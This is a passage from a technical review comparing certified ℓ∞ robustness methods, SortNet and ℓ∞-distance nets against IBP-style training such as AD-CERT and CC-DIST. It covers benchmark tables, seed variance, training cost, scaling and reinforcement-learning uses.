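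In the headline results, the head lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 40.39% to 39.99% and raised it at 2/255 from 56.67% to 56.94%. These are the best of eight runs. The full results, in per cent, are:

| ε | Network | Clean, median | Certified, median | Certified, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SortNet | 65.83 | 56.22 | 55.97 to 56.67 |
| 2/255 | SortNet with head | 67.58 | 56.47 | 56.14 to 56.94 |
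| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.45 | 40.08 | 39.29 to 40.39 |
| 8/255 | SortNet with head | 54.10 | 39.51 | 38.90 to 39.99 |

The gain of 0.25 points in median certified accuracy at 2/255 could easily be chance. The gain in clean accuracy is real, because the worst hybrid run (66.99%) beat the best plain run (66.00%). At 8/255, the loss of 0.57 points is probably real, because it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

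Looser certificates may explain that loss, because the best hybrid and the best plain network had nearly the same accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 (41.58% and 41.50%). A tighter bound for the head might recover part of the loss.

### TinyImageNet and 64 × 64 ImageNet

The head has been most useful on datasets with many classes. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the 2021 hybrid reached a certified accuracy of 16.31%, compared with 11.04% for the plain ℓ∞-distance net and 15.86% for the best earlier network, a CROWN-IBP model that needed 33 times as many operations.

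For SortNet, Zhang and colleagues used a head on TinyImageNet and on a version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. This second dataset has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, and the head for it has 2,048 hidden units instead of 512. All accuracies are in per cent, at ε = 1/255:

| Dataset | Network | Seconds per epoch | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
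| TinyImageNet | CROWN-IBP | 1,256 | 27.82 | 20.52 | 15.86 |
| TinyImageNet | SortNet with head | 39 | 24.17 | 20.57 | 17.92 |
| TinyImageNet | Larger SortNet with head | 156 | 25.69 | 21.57 | 18.18 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | CROWN-IBP | 16,269 | 16.23 | 10.26 | 8.73 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | SortNet with head | 715 | 13.48 | 10.93 | 9.02 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Larger SortNet with head | 2,192 | 14.79 | 11.93 | 9.54 |

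The larger version applies the same extractor to four overlapping crops of 60 by 60 pixels and gives the head all the resulting features. This takes about four times as much computation but adds few weights.

On ImageNet, the smaller network trained almost 23 times as fast per epoch as CROWN-IBP, and the larger network 7 times as fast. Training the larger network for the full 300 epochs took about four days on two GPUs. However, much of the speed advantage comes from the size of the networks, since the CROWN-IBP model for TinyImageNet needs about 30 times as many operations as the smaller SortNet hybrid. CROWN-IBP also had to run with batches of 32 images to fit in the test GPU's memory, which probably slowed it down. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs.

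SortNet's lead in certified accuracy is solid on ImageNet, where all eight runs of both versions beat CROWN-IBP, but less clear on TinyImageNet. There, a 2021 IBP method by Shi and co-workers certified 17.64% and took 284 seconds per epoch. Its accuracy equals the median of the larger SortNet hybrid, whose 18.18% is again the best of eight runs. Newer IBP-style methods have done better on TinyImageNet.

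### When to add a head

A reasonable rule is to leave the head out for ten classes and a large radius, and to add it for hundreds of classes and a small radius. Plain SortNet is simpler and slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes this setting from a comparison of methods for ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods perform best there.

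The radius probably matters because the box around the features grows with ε, so the head's bounds are tightest when ε is small. Zhang and colleagues also note in their follow-up that ℓ∞-distance nets work best at larger radii and are harder to train well at 2/255 than conventional networks.

There are exceptions to the rule:

- On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a head is worth adding for its 1.75 points of clean accuracy, even with only ten classes.
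- With the old hinge loss, the plain network does worse than the hybrid at 8/255, but changing the loss helps more than adding a head.
- On MNIST at 0.1, the smaller of the two usual radii, the 2021 head slightly lowered certified accuracy.
- If an application needs a certified radius for every image, the plain network gives it directly, while the hybrid needs a search.

The evidence for the advice on many classes is weaker than for the advice on CIFAR-10, because the SortNet paper reports no results for a plain SortNet on TinyImageNet or ImageNet, and the two ℓ∞-distance results on TinyImageNet come from different losses and schedules. Training a plain SortNet on TinyImageNet would show whether the head is necessary there.

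At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, whether to add the head matters mainly to someone already committed to SortNet. Melis and colleagues list the hybrid's 56.94% as SortNet's result in that setting, compared with 65.08% for their own IBP-style method.

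## Comparing certified accuracy with IBP-style training

In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 results, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in four of the five usual settings. A ReLU network was ahead in the fifth, CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Since then, IBP-style training has overtaken SortNet on TinyImageNet and on MNIST at both radii, and it has more than doubled the ReLU networks' lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. SortNet still leads by 4.55 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

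### The record up to 2022

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose by about eleven points in four years. All values are in per cent:

| Year | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 50.99 | 29.19 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| 2021 | ℓ∞-distance net with a head | 50.80 | 35.42 |
| 2021 | IBP, improved by Shi and co-workers | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| 2021 | ℓ∞-distance net with the combined loss | 54.30 | 40.06 |
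| 2022 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Gowal and colleagues originally reported 32.04% for IBP. Zhang and colleagues instead list 29.19%, from the CROWN-IBP paper, because the original result may not be reproducible.

Shi and co-workers kept the pure interval loss, but chose starting weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer and added penalties that stabilize the first epochs. Their certified accuracy was within half a point of the 2021 hybrid's. The two approaches stayed about level for a few months, until the combined loss put the ℓ∞-distance net five points ahead.

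Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that designing suitable Lipschitz networks may be a better route to ℓ∞ certificates than devising new bounds for ordinary networks. But in their own results at 2/255, SortNet certified 56.94%, less than the 60.5% certified by COLT, a 2020 method that trains ordinary ReLU networks by combining adversarial training with provable bounds. They claimed the lead only among methods that certify in a reasonable time, since COLT needed about 100,000 seconds for the test set. At 8/255, COLT certified only 27.5%. So even before the newer methods appeared, ReLU networks did well at the small radius but poorly at the large one.

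### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

An attack gives a loss no higher than the true worst case, and IBP gives a loss no lower than it. Most of the newer methods train on a loss between the two. This loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case, so a verifier has to certify the trained network.

In the two-pixel network used earlier to explain IBP, if the rival's score is 0.7, the true worst-case margin is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, but the margin computed with IBP is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1.

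- **MTL-IBP** computes one loss from the attacked image and another from the IBP bounds, then adds them with weights 1 − α and α.
- **CC-IBP** mixes the margins with the same weights and computes a single loss from the result. With α = 0.5, the margin here is 0.
- **SABR** applies IBP to a smaller box around the attacked image, moved inwards if necessary so that it stays inside the full box. With half the radius, the small box can cover [0.55, 0.65] for the first pixel and [0.4, 0.5] for the second. IBP then gives a lowest score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7 and a margin of 0. The small box still contains an image with the lowest possible score, but IBP overestimates the danger by half as much.
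- **TAPS** splits the network in two. IBP computes a box for the outputs of the first part, and an attack searches that box for the values that do the most harm in the second part. The attack tends to miss the worst case, which offsets some of IBP's overestimate. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller box.

In MTL-IBP, the weight α ranges from 0 for pure adversarial training to 1 for pure IBP training. Melis and colleagues use the same kind of weight in their own method, and tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply because the networks became too hard to verify.

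Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the one to be certified. The teacher is accurate and withstands attacks, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-DIST, which trains the new network, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's features, the values just before the last linear layer. CC-DIST mixes the student's features under attack with their IBP bounds to get an interval for each feature, then penalizes the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that interval. The rest of the training loss is the CC-IBP loss.

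AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on the attacked x) + α · IBP loss.

The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so it sets a finite target for the margin, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger one. For example, if the teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the student's scores for them should differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother.

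### Retuned baselines and the position in 2026

Certified training methods were hard to compare because different papers used different networks and training schedules. In 2025 Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev released CTBench, a library that trains the main methods in one code base. According to Melis and colleagues, the retuned methods in CTBench generally certify more images than the original papers reported.

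Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on CTBench and followed its standard training setup. Training starts with one epoch at ε = 0, then ε rises smoothly for 20 to 120 epochs. The setup uses the starting weights and penalties from Shi and co-workers and, in most settings, adds an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. For methods with a mixed loss, it also averages the weights over part of training. The network has seven convolutional and linear layers.

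Plain IBP shows how much a better recipe can achieve with the same kind of bound. These are its certified accuracies in per cent:

| Setting | Original IBP | Shi and co-workers, 2021 | CTBench, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.25 | 97.95 | 98.26 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.79 | 93.10 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.79 | 52.85 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.19 | 34.97 | 35.28 |
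| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 14.85 | 17.64 | 19.82 |

Retuned IBP now beats SortNet in three settings. The comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026 uses these figures, together with CTBench's results for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP. It takes the results for SortNet and CC-DIST from their original papers. The values are again certified accuracies in per cent, and the TAPS column gives the better of TAPS and STAPS:

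| Setting | SortNet | IBP | SABR | TAPS | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.14 | 98.26 | 98.40 | 98.52 | 98.37 | – | 98.53 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.40 | 93.80 | 93.68 | 93.95 | 93.90 | – | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 56.94 | 55.99 | 63.61 | 64.21 | 64.41 | 64.60 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40.39 | 35.28 | 35.34 | 35.25 | 35.41 | 35.52 | 35.84 |
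| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 18.18 | 19.82 | 20.96 | 22.31 | 27.73 | 27.88 | 28.19 |

SortNet has lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT in four settings. The gaps are 0.39 and 0.58 points in the two MNIST settings, 8.14 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 10.01 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet is well above all the ReLU methods, which are between 35% and 36%.

Clean accuracy follows the same pattern. At 2/255, SortNet classifies 67.72% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with 79.21% for AD-CERT and 81.55% for CC-DIST. At 8/255, the three are within 1.5 points of each other. On TinyImageNet, SortNet's clean accuracy of 25.69% is lower than AD-CERT's certified accuracy, so SortNet would trail AD-CERT in certified accuracy even if it certified every image it classified correctly.

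### Whether the proof method decides the order

The comparison measures each network together with its verification method, which is much more extensive for the ReLU networks. SortNet certifies an image with one run of the network, plus interval bounds through the head if there is one. For the ReLU networks, Melis and colleagues first run AutoAttack on each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, they try a series of increasingly strong verifiers, from IBP up to a complete branch-and-bound search, with an overall limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

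The attack results limit how much the proof method could matter. Together with the certified accuracies, they give these ranges for true robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Setting | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.14 to 98.21 | 98.53 to 98.55 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.40 to 94.64 | 93.98 to 94.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 56.94 to 57.83 | 65.08 to 68.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 40.39 to 41.50 | 35.84 to 36.69 |
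| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 18.18 to 21.57 | 28.19 to 31.14 |

SortNet's upper ends come from a 100-step PGD attack, and AD-CERT's come from AutoAttack, which is stronger. A stronger attack could only lower SortNet's upper ends.

In four settings the ranges do not overlap, so no verifier could reverse the order. At 8/255, SortNet certifies more images than AD-CERT classifies correctly under attack, so its lead there must be a real difference in robustness. The adversarially trained teacher at that radius classifies 41.99% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, only 1.6 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The teacher is much more accurate than SortNet on unperturbed images, though, at 73.55%.

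On MNIST at 0.3, the ranges do overlap. A perfect verifier could put either network ahead, so AD-CERT's lead of 0.58 points does not show that it is more robust there.

### Best runs, medians and random seeds

The SortNet figures in the comparison are the best of eight runs. Using the medians instead puts SortNet slightly further behind in four settings and shrinks its lead at 8/255 from 4.55 to 4.24 points. The SortNet figures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet come from networks with a conventional head.

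AD-CERT's headline figures involve some selection too. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, which led to certified accuracies between 35.21% and 35.84%, and they report the highest. They also trained three networks with different random seeds for AD-CERT and two of its competitors. The table adds SortNet's eight runs, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and in per cent:

| Method | Runs | Typical certified accuracy | Standard deviation |
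|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 8 | 40.08 (median) | 0.35 |
| AD-CERT | 3 | 35.78 (mean) | 0.15 |
| MTL-IBP | 3 | 35.05 (mean) | 0.90 |
| CC-DIST | 3 | 34.68 (mean) | 0.32 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but SortNet's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Even its worst run, at 39.29%, is 3.5 points above AD-CERT's mean. The order of the ReLU methods at this radius is much less certain, because the best and worst of them are 0.59 points apart in the main comparison, which is less than MTL-IBP's standard deviation.

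*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) appears to cast doubt on all such comparisons. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds and tried to verify each on the same 100 images, allowing five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although the networks' clean accuracies were almost identical. They list eleven papers that report improvements smaller than this spread and give no confidence intervals. Both of the 2021 papers on ℓ∞-distance nets are on the list, with gains of 2.04 and 4.64 points.

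However, these ten networks were trained ordinarily, with no attacks or bounds in the loss, and such networks lose their certificates within a narrow range of radii. The average fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Two networks that lose their certificates at radii only 0.001 apart can therefore differ by 30 points at 0.007. Training for certificates removes most of this instability. On MNIST at 0.3, a radius more than forty times as large, SortNet's eight runs have a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The list also omits the repeated runs in the second ℓ∞-distance paper, which gives medians of eight runs and, in some experiments, standard deviations.

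Le and Cao's criticism of picking the best seed applies here. They argue that it treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new ones. They split their 100 images into halves and counted how many each network certified in each half. The correlation between the two counts was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on photographs of frost on Mars. For SortNet at 8/255, reporting the best run instead of the median adds 0.31 points, and some of that gain would probably disappear on new images.

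The choice of test images also affects the comparison. The differences between SortNet and AD-CERT on MNIST are only about twice the sampling error of a difference between two independent tests, so these leads warrant caution.

### Tuning and architecture

CTBench retuned the IBP-style methods, but nobody seems to have retuned SortNet, whose scores still come from the 2022 recipe. Retuning raised plain IBP's certified accuracy above the 2021 result by 0.31 and 0.70 points on MNIST, 3.14 and 0.31 on CIFAR-10, and 2.18 on TinyImageNet. If SortNet gained as much, it would reach 94.10% on MNIST at 0.3, slightly above AD-CERT. It would still be five points behind on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and almost eight behind on TinyImageNet. SortNet's gains could differ from IBP's, but this comparison suggests which gaps tuning might close.

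CC-DIST had lower certified accuracy when Melis and colleagues retrained it in CTBench with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. It fell from the 64.60% reported in the original paper to 59.80% at 2/255, from 27.88% to 23.57% on TinyImageNet, and by just under one point at 8/255. The main difference from the original set-up was the teacher, and they acknowledge that more tuning might recover part of the loss. A gap of four or five points at a small radius can therefore come from the set-up alone, but a gap of eight or ten is harder to explain that way.

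On CIFAR-10, SortNet has the disadvantage that all its layers are fully connected, so each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. The ReLU networks are convolutional and apply each small filter across the whole image, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can recognize it in another. This usually helps with photographs, and Zhang and colleagues name convolutional designs as a direction for future work.

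The limited evidence so far does not show that convolution would help. In 2021, a convolutional ℓ∞-distance hybrid had a certified accuracy about one percentage point lower at 8/255 than the fully connected hybrid. The larger SortNet for TinyImageNet is partly convolutional, but it shares weights between only four positions. Neither network combined the improved loss with the depth and small filters of a modern convolutional network.

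Other differences favour SortNet. It has more than 120 million weights, and it was trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, compared with 160 or 240 in the CTBench schedule. The long schedule accounts for little of the lead, though, because SortNet did almost as well at 8/255 with 1,800 epochs.

AD-CERT and CC-DIST also use teachers during training, while SortNet does not. The teachers require no additional images, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a teacher might help SortNet too. This would be simple to test because AD-CERT's first term requires only class probabilities, which SortNet can produce once its scores are multiplied by the learned scale from the combined loss.

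### Training on generated images

More training images can raise SortNet above 40.39%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes experiments that added one, five or ten million images from a generative model to the training data. It appears to be an earlier version of *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, which Altstidl and co-workers published in 2024. These are SortNet's certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

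| Training data | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 39.72 | 37.44 |
| Original and generated images | 41.32 | 41.78 |

The best result, 41.78%, is 1.39 points above SortNet's published record and 2.06 points above the best result on the original images in the same experiments, 39.72%. That rerun on the original images falls within the range of the eight runs in the SortNet paper, so an independent group has roughly reproduced SortNet's score.

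Melis and colleagues omit the 41.78% result from their comparison, where the highest score at this radius is 40.39%. The omission is reasonable because their own networks had only the original images, but it means their table is not a complete list of record scores. Without additional data, 40.39% is the highest score in either paper. A ReLU network trained on generated images might also improve, so 41.78% should not be compared with 35.84%.

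These results are evidence about whether SortNet's gain comes from the sorted values or from the dropout effect of the random masks. If the experimenters removed dropout by setting ρ to zero, the network in the right-hand column is effectively an ℓ∞-distance net. It does 2.28 points worse than SortNet on the original images and 0.46 points better with generated images. At this radius, the masks therefore seem to help mainly by reducing overfitting, and the additional sorted values seem to contribute little by themselves. The 0.46-point difference is close to the usual variation between runs, so it does not show that the masks hurt performance when data is plentiful.

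Generated images helped much more on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.2% to 17.28%. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, as does TinyImageNet, so the ℓ∞-distance net may have failed on TinyImageNet partly because each class had too few images, and not only because there were many classes. Training on generated TinyImageNet images would test this directly.

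More data is unlikely to be enough by itself. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which certified accuracy rose by about five points each time the number of training images doubled. Adding even one million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 is more than four doublings, yet SortNet improved by only about two points. Brau and colleagues also expect the benefit of generated data to run out eventually.

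### Why SortNet leads only at 8/255

No verifier could close the gap at 8/255, so loose certificates for the ReLU networks cannot explain SortNet's lead. The theoretical limits of interval bounds do not explain it either, because they do not rule out a certifiable ReLU network at this radius. The remaining explanations concern the drawbacks of each kind of training.

Between 2/255 and 8/255, SortNet goes from 8.14 points behind AD-CERT to 4.55 points ahead, a swing of 12.69 points. Plain IBP makes it possible to divide this swing into two parts:

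| CIFAR-10, points of certified accuracy | 2/255 | 8/255 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet's lead over plain IBP | 0.95 | 5.11 | 4.16 |
| AD-CERT's lead over plain IBP | 9.09 | 0.56 | −8.53 |

About two thirds of the swing comes from the ReLU networks, because mixing attacks into the loss adds nine points of certified accuracy at the small radius and almost none at the large one. The other third comes from SortNet's growing advantage over plain IBP.

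AD-CERT's settings suggest a reason for the larger part. The best α was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.0075 on MNIST at 0.1 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on MNIST at 0.3. At the small radii, training can rely almost entirely on attacks, with a little weight on IBP to keep the network verifiable. At the large radii, IBP needs as much weight as the attacks, and the network ends up close to one trained with IBP alone. This is probably because larger boxes switch many more ReLUs on or off, which leaves the verifier with too many cases unless IBP has already made the network simple. Melis and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the values of α.

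A plausible explanation for the smaller part is that the two constraints depend differently on ε. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz at every radius, so that restriction limits it even when ε is tiny, whereas a ReLU network only has to be stable enough for its training radius. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. As ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy falls by 25.52 points, from 79.21% to 53.69%, while plain SortNet's falls by 11.12 points, from 65.96% to 54.84%.

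The Lipschitz constraint itself may not be what limits SortNet at small radii. A 1-Lipschitz network can certify the whole CIFAR-10 training set at either radius, so the constraint allows a much better fit. Sparse gradients may prevent training from finding one, and the fully connected layers may prevent a good fit from generalizing to new images. Melis and colleagues mention the sparse gradients and lack of smoothness as open problems. Training a deep convolutional SortNet at 2/255 would at least partly separate the effect of the architecture from that of the constraint.

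The MNIST results are hard to explain by radius alone. If SortNet's advantage simply grew with the radius, it should be greatest at MNIST's larger radius, 0.3, but SortNet is slightly behind there. That radius is almost ten times 8/255. It is also large relative to the distance between classes, at 81% of the greatest radius that the training images allow, compared with 30% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both kinds of network are above 93% on MNIST, so there may be too little room for an advantage to show. Or the advantage may have more to do with CIFAR-10 than with large radii.

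The claim that SortNet is better at large radii is therefore based on results at two radii on one dataset. Linear interpolation between these results would put the crossover near 6/255, but two points cannot show whether the change is gradual. Training both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, 6/255 and 16/255 would locate the crossover and show whether SortNet's lead keeps growing beyond 8/255.

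## Deciding when these networks are worth using

On accuracy alone, SortNet and ℓ∞-distance nets are the better choice only in settings like CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The compute required, the image size and the kind of task can change that choice in either direction.

### Training and certification time

For their SortNet paper, Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same graphics card, an RTX 3090. The last column gives the time to certify all 10,000 test images:

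| Method | Seconds per training epoch | Seconds to certify |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 14.0 | 8.00 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 18.9 | 1.73 |
| IBP, original | 19.0 | 2.74 |
| CROWN-IBP, later version | 45.0 | 4.02 |
| IBP, Shi and co-workers | 70.4 | 4.02 |
| CROWN-IBP, original | 87.2 | 7.01 |
| COLT | 252 | about 100,000 |

SortNet trains five times as fast per epoch as the IBP training by Shi and co-workers, but only 1.4 times as fast as the original IBP. The networks and programs differ, so these ratios do not measure the methods alone. COLT's figure is an average over four training stages, which range from 51 to 385 seconds per epoch.

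Zhang and colleagues call their certified training "free" because one step takes about as long as a step of ordinary training. But SortNet needs many more steps. Its 3,000 epochs take 11.7 hours, and the IBP program of Shi and co-workers could run almost 600 epochs in that time. With the CTBench schedules of 160 or 240 epochs, that program would finish in 3.1 or 4.7 hours. This estimate is rough because it combines one program's speed with another's schedule, but SortNet's full training clearly takes longer, even though each epoch is faster.

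Current IBP-style methods need more compute per step. According to Melis and colleagues, a step of AD-CERT takes as much compute as IBP and a PGD attack combined, plus one run of the teacher. The teacher also has to be trained first.

Certification can also be fast without a Lipschitz network. IBP certifies the test set in less time than SortNet takes to find the ten largest entries for each unit. The slow part of the newer methods is the complete verifier, which Melis and colleagues allow up to 1,000 seconds per image.

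On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 331 test images survive the attack on the AD-CERT network, but the verifier does not prove them robust. If it used its full limit of 1,000 seconds on each, they would take 92 hours. At 8/255 there are 85 such images, which would take about 24 hours. Several machines can share the work, and a laboratory that certifies a network once before release may find this acceptable, but a deployed system that needs a proof for every new image cannot wait that long for each one.

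### Image size and convolution

The fully connected design becomes impractical for large photographs, a problem that convolutional layers avoid. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a first layer of 5,120 units would need 771 million weights, compared with 16 million for CIFAR-10.

In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a convolutional ℓ∞-distance network with a conventional head on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It has five convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters and 128 or 256 channels, followed by a fully connected ℓ∞-distance layer of 512 units and the head. Accuracies are in per cent:

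| Hybrid network | Operations per image | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 123 million | 50.80 | 37.06 | 35.42 |
| Convolutional | 566 million | 49.17 | 37.23 | 34.30 |

The convolutional layers have only about 1.6 million weights, but they apply every filter at many positions, which explains the large number of operations.

Looser certificates, rather than lower robustness, could explain all of the convolutional network's deficit in certified accuracy. It did slightly better under attack than the fully connected network, and the gap between its PGD and certified accuracy is 2.93 points, compared with 1.64 for the fully connected one. Zhang and colleagues called the results preliminary and reused the fully connected network's settings without tuning them.

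For now, using the fully connected design loses little on small, centred images. Large photographs, in which objects can appear anywhere, would first require developing a convolutional version, so an IBP-style method is the safer starting point for them.

### Scale and the choice of norm

Lipschitz networks that certify robustness to Euclidean (ℓ2) changes have grown much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. At a Euclidean radius of 1, they raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks, and accuracy kept improving with size. The largest SortNet in the 2022 paper, built for ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, has 204 million parameters.

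The method behind these networks relies on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its Euclidean length. A layer built from one is 1-Lipschitz and never shrinks the difference between two inputs. Earlier methods computed such a matrix from unconstrained parameters at each step, which was slow. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a power series approximate it well, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Once per epoch, they replace the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

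This approach has no direct equivalent under ℓ∞. Suppose a square matrix never changes the ℓ∞ norm of a vector. The absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1, or the matrix would enlarge some vector. Each column must also contain an entry of 1 or −1, or the matrix would shrink the vector that has a single 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. All other entries in the same row as this 1 or −1 must be 0, so every row has exactly one nonzero entry. The matrix can therefore only reorder its inputs and flip their signs, so training cannot adjust it gradually. Under ℓ∞, mixing inputs without loss requires nonlinear operations such as maxima, whose sparse gradients make ℓ∞-distance nets hard to train.

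Other parts of the design would carry over to a SortNet. Hu and colleagues replace convolutions with shifts that move some channels one position to the side. A shift only reorders values, so it is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ too. It could give a SortNet access to neighbouring positions with almost no extra computation, although a fixed shift does not learn filters.

A large Euclidean network also cannot simply replace an ℓ∞ one. If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changes of about 0.66 brightness levels, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel.

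It is unclear whether SortNet would also keep improving with size. On ImageNet, the larger version gained only about half a percentage point of certified accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that even larger models would do better. Building a very large SortNet would therefore be a research project.

### Control tasks and video games

The best-documented use outside image classification is SortRL, Nie and colleagues' method for choosing actions. In their setting, the attacker changes what the network observes but not the real state of the game. If the network's first action is certified, the attacker cannot change it, so the game reaches the same state as it would without an attack, apart from chance events. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so if every action in an episode is certified, the attack has no effect on the score.

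One uncertified action breaks this chain, because it may lead to states that never occur in an undisturbed game. Nie and colleagues measured the share of certified actions in undisturbed games at 1/255. SortRL reached 99.98% in RoadRunner and 99.69% in BankHeist, compared with 99.42% and 98.17% for RADIAL, an earlier method that trains with robustness bounds. In BankHeist, about three of every 1,000 actions lack a certificate with SortRL, compared with 18 with RADIAL. SA-DQN, another earlier method, also reached 100% in Pong and Freeway, so the advantage depends on the game.

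These rates need checking before anyone relies on them. Nie and colleagues' formula counts an action as certified if the margin between the two highest scores is at least 2ε. This is valid for a pure SortNet, but their game networks end in two ordinary linear layers. They used IBP to make these layers robust, and the formula would also have to use a worst-case margin from IBP.

SortRL's scores under attack follow a pattern similar to the one on CIFAR-10, with the clearest advantage at large radii. Nie and colleagues compared it with BCL, which increases the strength of the attacks in stages during training. The last column shows the best BCL variant at each radius:

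| Game | ε | SortRL | BCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 5/255 | 39,924 | 42,490 |
| RoadRunner | 10/255 | 35,297 | 37,865 |
| RoadRunner | 15/255 | 32,433 | 25,325 |
| BankHeist | 5/255 | 1,299 | 1,226 |
| BankHeist | 10/255 | 1,266 | 1,224 |
| BankHeist | 15/255 | 1,194 | 962 |
| Freeway | 10/255 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Freeway | 15/255 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Freeway | 20/255 | 27.2 | 21.2 |

In RoadRunner, BCL scores higher than SortRL at the two smaller radii, though the reported spreads are large enough that these differences could be due to chance. SortRL's lead over the other methods at 5/255, described earlier, therefore does not extend to BCL. None of these scores is certified.

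Nie and colleagues also tested four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The inputs were a few measurements instead of an image, and the network had five SortNet layers of 640 units and no conventional head. It learned from 50,000 recorded states paired with the teacher's actions. As the attacks grew to a radius of 0.2 in normalized units, its reward fell much more slowly than the teacher's. Without attacks, it did slightly worse than the teacher on MountainCar and LunarLander.

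Sensor data of this kind may suit ℓ∞ certificates better than photographs do. Manufacturers often state a maximum error for each sensor, and dividing each measurement by its maximum error turns these limits into a single radius of 1. A certificate at that radius covers every combination of errors within the specifications. With so few inputs, fully connected layers are also practical to compute.

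SortRL handles only tasks with a fixed list of actions. For a continuous output, such as a steering angle, a 1-Lipschitz network would guarantee that the output moves by at most ε multiplied by any factor used to convert it to degrees. This guarantee is simpler than the one for a class or an action because it needs no margin, but Nie and colleagues did not test it.

### Changes the guarantee does not cover

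Many everyday changes besides rotation alter some pixels by much more than ε. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn black pixels white along its edges, which is a change of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Brightening a photograph by 10% of the full range changes its pixels by about 25/255, roughly three times a radius of 8/255.

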